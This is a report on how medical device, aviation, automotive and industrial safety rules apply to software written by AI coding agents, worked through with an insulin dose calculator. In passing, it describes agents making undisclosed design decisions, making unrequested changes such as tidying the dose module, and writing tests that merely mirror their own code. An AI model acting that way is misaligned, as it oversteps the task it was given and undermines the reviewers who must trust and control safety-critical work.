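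The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. It still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance pairs examples on either side of the line:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees |
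|---|---|
| Predicting the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same recommendation when the software also analyses spectroscopy data |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |

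The boundary is unclear in places. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two medical device lawyers, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that makers can't tell how far ahead a prediction must look. Another of the FDA's examples allows estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, so three months may be far enough, but a maker whose tool looks one week ahead has little guidance. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff Faruq and Deoras (2026) list the antibiotic example as having one clinically appropriate output, which is puzzling because doctors can often choose between several reasonable antibiotics.

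The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) also widens what counts as a low-risk wellness product. The agency had previously warned WHOOP, a fitness wristband maker, that estimating blood pressure was inherently a medical purpose. It now accepts such estimates from non-invasive sensors if the maker intends them only for wellness and validates any values that resemble clinical ones. The product may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users because the product can suggest they seek advice without explaining why.

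Lawyers disagree about how much these changes matter. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software the next day. Gonzalez and Newberger also see a push towards deregulation and ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". By contrast, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the decision-support changes incremental, and Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* finds more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale revision.

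Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different products. Little has changed for software that reads scans, sounds urgent alarms or tells patients how to treat themselves. But a risk score for doctors, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device, may now reach them without any FDA review. Doctors can easily use a coding agent to build tools that produce risk scores and treatment suggestions, so the deregulatory reading seems closer to the truth for AI-built tools. The change is also easy to reverse. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA could have read Criterion 3 more broadly but instead chose enforcement discretion, which it can withdraw.

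### The EU and UK tests

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, whether software is a device depends first on the purpose its maker states. Software that only stores, transmits or retrieves records is not a device, but software that processes an individual patient's data for a medical purpose generally is. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision-support software. In 2017, under the earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, does not count drug-interaction alerts for clinicians as devices if they show their basis.

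Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I, where the maker can usually declare compliance without outside review. From class IIa upwards, which includes even fairly modest decision aids, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that audits device makers.

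In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put more low-risk software in class I and relax some conditions for devices that hospitals make for themselves. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the changes become law, and the current Rule 11 applies until then.

Britain's rules derive from older EU directives. The official guidance *Clinical calculators* bases a calculator's status on whether the intended user can easily verify the result. A tool that adds up points for a stroke-risk score is unlikely to be a device, while one that calculates a complex cardiovascular risk score probably would be. A calculator tied to a specific drug is likely to be a device however simple its arithmetic. The maker also needs evidence, such as user studies, that users can check the calculation. This is a sensible test for AI-built tools because it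 considers whether users can catch errors, though it offers little protection against a wrong formula that they trust.

### How a clinician's tool can stay outside full review

Under eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice" don't have to register with the FDA. The FDA gives the example of a Dr. XYZ, who builds an app that records patients' heart signals through a phone. Dr. XYZ may give it to patients and let other doctors in the same group practice do so too, without registering, listing the app or submitting it for review. The exemption ends if Dr. XYZ promotes the app for general use by other doctors. Either way, the app is a device and the doctor is responsible for the patients' care.

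This exemption is generous. It does not require practitioners to test the software or keep records of how it works, and it does not limit the number of patients. The FDA's example extends to telehealth networks, which can have far more patients than a small device company has customers. Pearl's app would easily qualify, even the version that misses a single dangerous reading. The exemption dates from 1977, when building a device took so much effort and skill that few doctors would have tried. Its wording covers practitioners, so a hospital whose IT department builds tools for all its staff may not qualify.

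A related exemption covers devices made solely for research, teaching or analysis. A study that tries the software on patients may still fall under the FDA's separate rules for investigational devices. Whether it does depends on the intended use and the claims the study evaluates, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*.

The EU requires more of in-house developers. Article 5(5) of its regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without a notified body, as long as it does not transfer them to another legal entity or produce them on an industrial scale. The institution must justify in writing why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must also work under an appropriate quality system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about the device, and learn from its clinical use. The device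 must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements. A well-run university hospital can do all this, but it would be hard for a single GP who has just built an app.

Wellness claims can also keep an app from being regulated as a medical device. An app that encourages exercise and healthy eating may mention that these habits can help people live well with type 2 diabetes. But the claims must match what the app does. Under the FDA's policy, an app loses its wellness status if its screens include diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or prompts for specific medical action. Pearl's app includes such prompts, so it wouldn't qualify even if it were called a wellness app.

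Developers who don't know the medical device rules are not exempt from them, but their ignorance probably keeps many tools from being reviewed. A doctor who has never heard of Rule 11 can publish an app without being prompted to check whether it is a medical device, since neither a coding agent nor a hosting platform has to ask about intended use. The regulator may find out only from a complaint or an injury, even though the duties applied all along.

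Privacy law applies on all of these routes. In the United States, most health care providers must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A practice must assess its security risks, restrict access to records, and tell patients about a breach within 60 days. It also needs a contract with any hosting or AI company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. HIPAA often does not apply to apps that developers offer directly to consumers, but the Federal Trade Commission's breach-notification rule may. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, whoever holds it.

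A health tool can be dangerous without being a medical device. If the exposed patient management system that Brunner described only stored and displayed records, it was probably not a device under EU rules, so privacy law was the patients' main protection.

### A dose calculator in five versions

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to build a calculator for background insulin, the long-acting kind taken once or twice a day. Under a common US guideline, adults with type 2 diabetes start on 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight a day, so an 80 kg patient would start on 8 to 16 units. The arithmetic is simple, but an insulin overdose can kill. The table gives only the likely status of five versions of the calculator, because regulators decide each case on its details.

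| Version | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private study aid with invented patients | Not a device | Not a device | Unlikely to be a device if it only shows worked examples |
| A tool that gives one dose for the doctor's own patients | Device, but the doctor need not register | Device; the in-house conditions apply | Likely a device |
| A website that shows other clinicians the range, the formula and the guideline | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, in class IIa or higher | Likely a device |
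| A product for hospitals that adjusts the dose using a continuous glucose monitor | Device under full oversight | Device, probably in class IIb or III | Device |
| An app that tells patients what to take | Device under full oversight | Device, probably in class IIb or III | Device |

The study aid is outside the US definition because the FDA doesn't count training tools as devices if they play no part in assessing a real patient. Under British guidance, however, a tool that performs the calculation is likely to be a device even if it is labelled "for educational purposes only", because it can do the same calculation for a real patient.

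The doctor's own tool and the website differ mainly in what they display. If the doctor's tool shows only "8 units", it gives a specific treatment instruction and fails Criterion 3. The FDA's new policy on single recommendations probably doesn't cover it, because 12 units would also be reasonable. If the website shows "8 to 16 units" with the patient's weight, the formula and the guideline, a clinician has options and can check the basis for them. An agent could change the display from a single dose to a range with its basis in seconds. Oddly, the website might reach thousands of doctors but fall outside the definition of a device, while the tool with a handful of patients falls within it.

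The hospital version is a device even if a doctor approves every dose, because readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern under Criterion 1, which the software therefore fails. An EU hospital that built the software for its own patients could instead use the in-house exemption.

One of the FDA's examples closely matches the patients' app. It is a program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected activity, and the FDA classes it as a device because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent. Decisions about background insulin are less urgent, but the patients' app would still be a device because it advises patients.

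### Whether "device" is the wrong category for AI

Some scholars think regulators should not treat AI as a medical device. Kim (2026) makes the fullest recent case for this view in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 for physical objects, and the FDA extended it to software in the late 1980s and later to AI models. Kim considers this a category error because conventional software is a set of instructions and a model is a set of statistical relationships, and neither is a physical object like a catheter.

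Kim reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI products, 96% of them through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. He argues that equivalence makes little sense for machine learning and that the route lets poorly tested products through. He also criticises the FDA for moving its checks from before release to afterwards. He considers reforms within device law, regulating medical AI as a drug, and creating a new FDA centre for it.

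The main reply is that the law groups these products by purpose, without implying that they are the same kind of thing. A patient who takes ten times the right dose of insulin is in the same danger whether the number came from a neural network, a formula or a misprinted chart. The FDA similarly argues that software for the same medical task carries the same level of risk on any platform. A separate regime for AI would also need a rule for which products it covers, which would be hard to draw because many products combine an AI model with ordinary code.

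Kim's figures are a serious criticism of the 510(k) route, but they are a stronger argument for stricter testing than for a new category. Most devices without AI also go through this route, and Congress could tighten it without defining a neural network.

The proposal would also do little about AI-built software. Kim is concerned with products that run AI models, so an insulin calculator that contains only a formula would stay under device law even if an AI agent wrote all of its code. Conventional code can also be lethal, and Kim gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s after its maker reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one.

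## What medical device software rules require of code written by AI

Once a health tool counts as a medical device, its maker has to show how it built and checked the software. The main standard for this is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015, before coding agents existed. Its requirements are the same whether a person or an AI writes the code. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which combines the original standard and its amendment, lets makers choose their own development method as long as they complete and document every required task. It also includes a checklist for small companies without a certified quality system.

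IEC 62304 is not law, but regulators and auditors expect makers to follow it. The FDA recognises the 2015 version, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, considers it the state of the art in Europe. The standard covers verification but leaves validation of the finished device to other standards, so following it doesn't ensure that the device helps patients.

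### Risk management under ISO 14971

IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971 for risk management. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies what could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls, checks that they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats the process as reports come in after release.

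Suppose a company sells hospitals a calculator that proposes a starting dose of background insulin at 0.2 units per kilogram. A nurse enters a patient's weight as 800 kilograms instead of 80, and the calculator proposes 160 units instead of 16. The hazard is too much insulin, the hazardous situation is a patient about to receive it, and the harm is dangerously low blood sugar, which can kill.

ISO 14971 ranks the possible controls. The best is to remove the danger through design, for example by taking the weight from the patient's record. The second is a protective measure, such as refusing to show any dose above a maximum, and the last is a warning in the instructions. The company chooses a maximum of 40 units, so staff must work out the dose by hand for anyone over 200 kg.

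The limit catches the typing slip but not every mistake. If the nurse enters the same patient's weight in pounds, as 176, the calculator proposes 35 units, more than double the right dose but still below the maximum. The company therefore needs a second control, such as a comparison with the last recorded weight. An agent can list dozens of such mistakes in a minute and may well include this one. But a clinician has to set the maximum, and someone with authority in the company has to accept the remaining risk.

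### Safety classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 scales its requirements to the worst harm the software could contribute to. Under the 2015 amendment, software is in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is in class B if the possible harm is non-serious injury, and in class C if it is serious injury or death.

| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
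|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements and tests of the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change control and handling of problem reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, checks of each unit and integration tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure for avoiding common defects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Separation of parts where risk control needs it | No | No | Yes |

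When choosing the class, the maker has to assume that the software will fail. The same rule applies to human-written code, so AI authorship doesn't change the class.

The insulin calculator starts in class C because an overdose can kill. Its 40-unit limit doesn't change that, because the limit is part of the same software and could fail with it. A separate prescribing system that rejects large doses could justify a lower class. So could a hospital procedure in which a pharmacist checks each dose, although the company would need to show that busy pharmacists catch the errors.

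### Following the dose limit from plan to release

The company first writes a development plan. For class C software, the plan has to cover the tools, so it should include any coding agent. For classes B and C, IEC 62304 also requires a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect the chosen programming technology may introduce, and evidence that these defects don't create unacceptable risk. The clause was presumably written for programming languages, but it suits coding agents well. A sensible list of defects for an agent would include invented packages, missing access controls and tests that just repeat what the code does.

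The requirements are written next, and one for the dose limit might read: "If the dose before rounding is above 40 units, show no dose and tell the user to calculate it by hand." The words "before rounding" matter because a patient who weighs 202 kg would need 40.4 units, and a program that rounds first would show 40. An agent can draft requirements and find contradictions between them, but a clinician should approve the wording, since an agent may otherwise decide details like this without telling anyone.

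The architecture divides the software into parts, and the company could put the dose calculation and its limit in one small module that no other part can bypass. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes a similar separation in UpDoc, an insulin management product in which an AI model talks to the patient and a separate service carries out a physician's dosing instructions. IEC 62304 lets makers give parts different safety classes if they can justify the separation, so the company could let the agent work freely on the help screens and keep the dose module short enough for an engineer to read in full.

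For class C software, the company also has to document a design for each unit in enough detail for someone to implement it correctly. An agent can write both the design and the code in seconds, but if it derives the design from finished code, the design will match the code even where the code is wrong. An engineer should therefore review the design with the hazard in mind and approve it before the agent writes the code.

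Unit tests then check the module at its limits. A weight of 200 kg should produce 40 units, and 201 kg should produce no dose. Other tests might leave the weight blank or enter a negative number. A system test repeats the nurse's mistake by entering 800 on the real screen and checks that the message appears. Agents write tests like these quickly and often well. IEC 62304 also requires the maker to evaluate whether the tests are adequate, and the agent that wrote them is poorly suited to do that.

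For each system test, the company must record the expected result, whether the software passed, any anomalies, the software version, the configuration, the test tools and the date. An AI agent may run the test, but the record must also name the person responsible for it.

Before release, the company confirms that it has finished all verification, lists the known faults and archives the version. Suppose the calculator's stop message appears in English on German screens. Even if a nurse can't read it, the calculator shows no dose, so the company might reasonably release the product with this fault. An agent can assemble the release record, but a person should decide whether to accept a known fault in a product that can kill.

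### Maintenance and problem reports

IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents follow from poor servicing, including inappropriate updates. The manufacturer may change controlled parts of the software only in response to an approved request. If an engineer asks an AI agent to correct a German-language message and the agent also tidies the dose module, the second change breaks this rule even if harmless. The manufacturer then has to undo the change or approve it, reassess the hazards and rerun the relevant tests.

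Suppose a hospital reports that the calculator proposed 35 units for an 80 kg patient. The company has to investigate the report, look for a pattern in earlier reports, tell the people affected, correct the fault through the same approval process and check that the correction works. An agent can search the code and old reports much faster than a person, but someone in the company has to decide whether to tell hospitals to stop using the calculator immediately.

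In the United States, the company must also consider whether the change needs a new FDA submission, unless the agency approved that kind of change in advance.

### Whether unread AI code is software of unknown provenance

Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) is either generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, such as an open-source charting library, or a previously developed component without adequate records of how it was developed.

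A maker has to record the name, supplier and version of each such component. For classes B and C, the maker also has to state what the component must do and what it needs to run, and check published lists of the component's faults for any that could cause harm. According to MedDeviceGuide, when the component changes, the maker has to assess the effect on the device, verify the component again and update the risk file if necessary. But the maker doesn't have to produce a detailed design for the component or test each of its units.

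Unread AI-written code resembles software in this category because nobody in the company wrote it, knows why it takes the form it does, or can produce a record of the reasoning behind it. The standard's wording supports classifying it this way in one case. If a doctor vibe-coded an algorithm two years before a company decided to sell it, the algorithm is a previously developed component without adequate records.

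The argument is much weaker for code that an agent writes during the project. This code is new, the company commissioned it for this device, and the company could have kept the records. If such code counted as SOUP, any developer could avoid the class C requirements by failing to document the work. The 2015 amendment also rules out claiming a whole medical device software system as SOUP, so at most a component could qualify.

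A popular library has thousands of users who find and publish its faults, and SOUP is tolerable because a company can check those published faults. That check would turn up nothing for an AI-written dose module, which has one user and no public list of faults. If the module were treated as SOUP, the company would also have to assess a new component every time the agent rewrote it. BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* sensibly treats the packages that an AI brings in as SOUP, and the code that the AI writes as code to review and verify like any other.

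The clause on legacy software is another possible shortcut, but only for software already legally on the market, so a new prototype doesn't qualify. The clause lets makers fill gaps in old records selectively, with system test records as the minimum.

### The draft second edition

IEC is working on a second edition that would replace the three classes with two "process rigor levels". NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes Level I as essentially the old class A and Level II as a combination of B and C. In *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Mannion (2025) expects this to add many requirements for class B software, which would have to meet those of class C. That isn't settled, because according to the Johner Institute, a German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could use their development plans to bring back something like classes B and C within Level II.

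The criteria are also still changing. IntuitionLabs reports that IEC's design specification, which guides the revision, reserves Level I for software that can't contribute to a hazardous situation and puts any software that implements a risk control in Level II. The insulin calculator would therefore be in Level II, because its dose limit is a risk control. *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Kaestner and Furlong, gives looser criteria, under which software qualifies for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Kaestner, a member of the drafting team, warns that the wording may change.

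Kaestner and Furlong expect stricter requirements at both levels. Makers would have to plan the architecture, document their verification methods and record how independent the checkers were. If one AI agent wrote both the code and its tests, the maker would have to record that. Level II would also require static code review, which examines the code without running it, so a maker that relied on tests alone to check AI-written code would not meet the requirements.

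The draft's guidance on AI covers health software that contains AI, so it doesn't address ordinary software that an AI agent wrote. IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts this guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

The new edition would cover all health software, including wellness apps and hospital record systems. It would therefore cover a patient management system like the one Brunner found exposed. The practice that built that system still wouldn't have to follow the standard unless a law, regulator or contract required it to. A hospital could, however, write the standard into its purchasing terms.

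None of this is in force. Kaestner explains in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that an earlier attempt at a second edition stalled because the parties couldn't agree. The first committee draft of the current attempt drew almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that the final-draft phase began in May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the Johner Institute's later account. IntuitionLabs still described the edition as a draft on 22 October, and makers can't claim conformity to a draft.

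### What the FDA asks for

Makers that need FDA permission to sell a device must submit documents about its software. FDA guidance from June 2023 sets two documentation levels. The Enhanced level applies if a fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the Basic level applies otherwise. Both include a description of the software, its requirements, a risk file, an architecture diagram, system test results and a list of unresolved faults. The Enhanced level adds the detailed design and the results of unit and integration tests.

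The FDA assesses this risk before considering any controls, while IEC 62304 takes controls outside the software into account. Because pharmacists check every dose, the insulin calculator could fall below class C under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation for the FDA. Neither the safety class nor the documentation level depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality system text for device makers with ISO 13485, the international quality standard, which its Quality Management System Regulation now incorporates. Makers have to plan, review, verify and validate their designs and control later changes. These requirements apply even to devices in the lowest US risk class if they are automated with software. Inspectors will look for evidence that the maker has followed its own procedures.

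Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers applying for permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, and a software bill of materials, which lists every commercial and open-source component. They must also be able to issue patches, and to do so as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The current guidance dates from February 2026 and replaces a June 2025 version, according to IntuitionLabs.

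The list of components can help a maker spot a package that an attacker registered under a name an agent had invented. It can't reveal missing access control, the most common flaw that Deng and colleagues found, because that flaw is in the application's own code. The duty to patch also makes it risky to sell code that nobody understands, because when a critical flaw appears, the maker needs a person, or an agent whose work a person can check, to fix it quickly without breaking the dose limit.

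Device makers also use AI-built software that never becomes part of a device, and ISO 13485 requires them to validate it for its intended use. FDA guidance finalised in September 2025 lets them match the validation effort to the risk. The maker defines what the software is for, asks whether a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, chooses the tests accordingly and keeps a record. A script that determines whether an insulin pump passes its final inspection needs planned tests with expected results, while informal testing may be enough for a tool that reminds staff about training.

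A coding agent that writes device code is arguably also software that the maker uses in its quality system. An agent can produce different code from the same request, so one successful test is weak evidence that its next output will work. In practice, makers have to check its output each time.

### Wrapping a prototype or rewriting it

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that a vibe-coded prototype can become a medical device without a complete rewrite. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this service and offers guaranteed clearance, so it has a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. Its main argument is that compliance depends on the evidence about the code, which a maker can add later. Even code written by a careful engineer is not compliant without that evidence.

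Innolitics gives a hypothetical example in which cardiologists vibe-code a program that detects early heart failure from a wearable heart monitor. The program works well on their data but has no documentation or error handling. Innolitics would first write down exactly what the program takes in and what it must produce. It would then analyse the hazards and build a wrapper, a layer of code that rejects bad input, catches crashes and blocks results outside the expected range. Next, it would list the third-party components and replace insecure ones. Finally, it would test the whole system and link each requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

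This argument holds only if the team can foresee the important hazards without understanding how the program reaches its answers, and if tests at the program's boundary will expose the important faults. A 40-unit limit in the insulin calculator's wrapper stops a dose of 160 units but passes the 35 units that resulted from a weight in pounds. If the AI-written code had a rare path that made the same conversion error, the wrapper would pass the resulting dose too. Testers would probably find that path only by luck or if they already knew it existed.

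Innolitics also points out that the FDA has accepted software without a screen, software in containers and agile development, in which teams work in short cycles. These precedents show that the agency cares little about which programming methods are in fashion. But people could read and understand the code in all of those cases, so the precedents are weak support for accepting code that nobody has read.

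The more cautious position is that someone must understand the code to maintain it and anticipate its hazards. StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding”* warns of undocumented code, invented functions and poor maintainability, and recommends AI for small, contained tasks that people can easily review. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* says that AI can write safety-critical code faster than teams can produce the evidence to justify it. A stricter version would have engineers write all the high-risk parts themselves.

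This position depends on two assumptions: that human understanding prevents faults that tests miss, and that code nobody has read will stay unread. The first is reasonable, though people who understood their code have written lethal bugs. The second is weaker, because an engineer can read AI-written code later and ask an agent to explain it. The results of Pan and colleagues also suggest that good tests solve part of the maintenance problem. But an agent's ability to extend a program doesn't show that anyone has foreseen how the program could hurt a patient.

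The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should write the first version of the dangerous parts. Innolitics calls code that no person has read "dark code", but under its own rules, someone must review the changes and sign them off before generated code is accepted. It also limits the length and complexity of each function, which makes review easier. Once its engineers have read the code, replaced the weak libraries and removed duplicated parts, much of the prototype may be new.

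For class A software, wrapping seems sensible, since the standard requires little beyond requirements, system tests and change control. For class C, the requirement for a detailed design already makes it hard to leave the code unread. Whether an engineer has checked every line of the dose module against the hazard analysis probably matters more than who wrote it. That check takes less than an hour for a 50-line module. If the risky logic is spread across 20,000 lines of a prototype, a rewrite may well be cheaper than a proper review.

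Neither side can cite a known test case. Innolitics analysed 2,589 FDA clearances of stand-alone medical software from 2016 to April 2026. It counts 963 of those products as AI-enabled, but that term describes what they contain, not how their code was written. It names no cleared device with AI-written code, although one would support its argument. UpDoc was cleared in December 2025, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) establishes that the company says its product uses a language model, but this isn't evidence that a language model wrote the product's code.

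Some cleared devices probably contain AI-written code by now, given how widely professional developers use agents. The FDA's public summaries seldom describe how a maker wrote its software, and makers have little reason to disclose it. The lack of public examples is therefore not evidence that the FDA would reject such a device, but it does mean that Innolitics has none to support its confidence.

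## How aviation, automotive and industrial standards treat tools that write code

Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery include schemes for deciding how far a maker may trust a tool that writes code, which IEC 62304 does not. They have these schemes because engineers in those fields have long used programs that turn diagrams into source code. The schemes differ in detail, but all require a team to either show that it can trust the tool or check everything the tool produces. The first option, called tool qualification, means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the team to skip some checks on its output.

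### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets FAA rules. DO-178C assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

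If engineers use a program to convert control diagrams into source code for level A aviation software, they don't have to qualify the program as long as they compare the code with the diagrams. If they skip the comparison, they have to qualify the program at TQL-1, the strictest of five tool qualification levels, which has 76 objectives. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for aviation software standards, gives this example and explains that most tools that need qualifying can miss an error but can't introduce one. These tools usually fall under TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how the tool was developed. Teams rarely qualify compilers, which translate source code into machine code, because they test the resulting program anyway.

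Qualification applies only within a specific airborne system, so a vendor can sell a package of evidence but not a coding agent qualified for every aircraft.

### Cars and industrial systems: ISO 26262 and IEC 61508

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, teams assign each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a fault in it could introduce or miss an error in safety-related software, and how likely they are to prevent or catch that error. A tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification if it can't introduce or miss such an error, or if later checks would almost certainly catch its errors. At TCL2 and TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool using a record of past use, an assessment of how the vendor developed it, validation tests, or proof that the vendor followed a safety standard. Because the level depends partly on each team's own checks, the same coding agent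 could be at TCL1 in one company and TCL3 in another.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, classifies tools by what they do. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running program. T2 tools help with testing and may miss faults. T3 tools produce output that contributes to the program. A team has to justify its choice of tool in every class. For a T3 tool, according to UL's *IEC 61508 Why tool qualification* (2024), it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the team must have effective ways to control failures that the tool's faults could cause.

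None of these schemes was designed for language models, but the table shows where an AI agent would probably fall if a team relied on its work without checking it.

| Standard | Agent that writes the code | Agent that only reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330, level A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL2 or TCL3 | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T2 |

In aviation, then, an AI reviewer would be much easier to qualify than an AI author. A team could use an unqualified AI reviewer as an extra check, but the reviewer would still need qualification before it could replace a required review. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the aviation industry, likewise says that any commercial verification tool needs qualification if nobody plans to review its output.

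### Why a language model is hard to qualify

The most basic obstacle is that a coding agent has no full specification. The documentation for a diagram-to-code program can define the correct code for each kind of block, so a tester can check the program's output for every block against it. A coding agent takes requests in ordinary language, and no document defines the correct code for each possible request. A tester gathering the evidence that IEC 61508 requires for a T3 tool would have nothing to compare the agent's output with.

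The output also varies, even when the input is the same. *Tool Qualification for AI*, a training page, lists this among the main difficulties, along with hidden reasoning and unexpected kinds of error. A team could download an open model and fix its settings so that the same input always gives the same code. This helps with record-keeping, but a small change in wording could still produce different code, and repeatable code can still be wrong.

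New versions are the third problem. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that code generation by these models would need the strictest category of qualification, and that each new version would have to repeat the long and expensive process. DO-330 lets a team analyse the effects of a change to a tool, which may limit the rework. That is practical when a vendor can list what it changed in a compiler, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour on any request. The five models that Churilov tested all came out within six months. IAR, which sells pre-certified tools to shorten certification, says that certifying a product under standards like IEC 61508 can take up to 12 months. Even if qualifying a model took half as long, a newer version could easily replace it before the process ended.

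Millions of people use coding agents, but that popularity alone doesn't count as evidence under ISO 26262. The standard accepts a record of past use only if the uses were comparable, the tool's specification hasn't changed, and someone collected the tool's faults systematically.

### Checking the output instead

If a team can't qualify the agent, its code has to pass every check that the standard requires for human-written code. For aircraft software, engineers review the code against its requirements and a coding standard, then test it. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run.

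Suppose software should deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. An agent mistakenly writes "or" instead of "and". The software passes a test where both conditions are true and another where both are false. Those two tests satisfy the coverage rule for level B, which requires each decision to come out both true and false. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The tester therefore has to include a case where the pilot pulls the lever in flight, which reveals the error because the reversers deploy.

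Coverage also reveals code that isn't tied to any requirement. Under DO-178C, teams derive their tests from the requirements, so if a branch never runs during testing, they have to find the missing test or requirement, remove the branch or justify keeping it. This is useful with agents because they often add precautions nobody requested. But an agent that writes its tests from the finished code can reach full coverage without checking the code against any requirement.

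For the most critical software, many of these checks need independence, meaning that someone other than the developer performs them. A second model is a weak substitute. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Elliot Kim and colleagues that more than 350 language models made substantially correlated errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

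### What regulators and standards bodies have said

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the clearest statement of any regulator. In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on a tool's output for safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing rule to AI, but the paper is not binding. Car regulators seem to have made no comparable statement.

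Most of the other new documents focus on products that run AI models. EASA's draft concept paper (2026), opened for comment until August, extends the agency's guidance to advanced automation, in which people may be remote or absent. A joint US and European standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will set out how to develop machine-learning components for aircraft. Tan reports that it was still a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard would not settle how to treat ordinary flight software that an AI agent wrote.

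ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has separate categories for AI used only during development, for example as an offline support tool. It also notes that mature safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it. ISO 22440, a draft standard, may offer more direct guidance. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026).

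### Coding rules and the 2025 comparison

Safety standards call for teams to follow a coding standard. The best-known coding standards come from MISRA, an association that began in the British car industry. MISRA rules forbid code that is legal in C or C++ but risky. For example, C allows a program to store −1 in a variable meant for numbers from 0 to 255, which may silently record 255.

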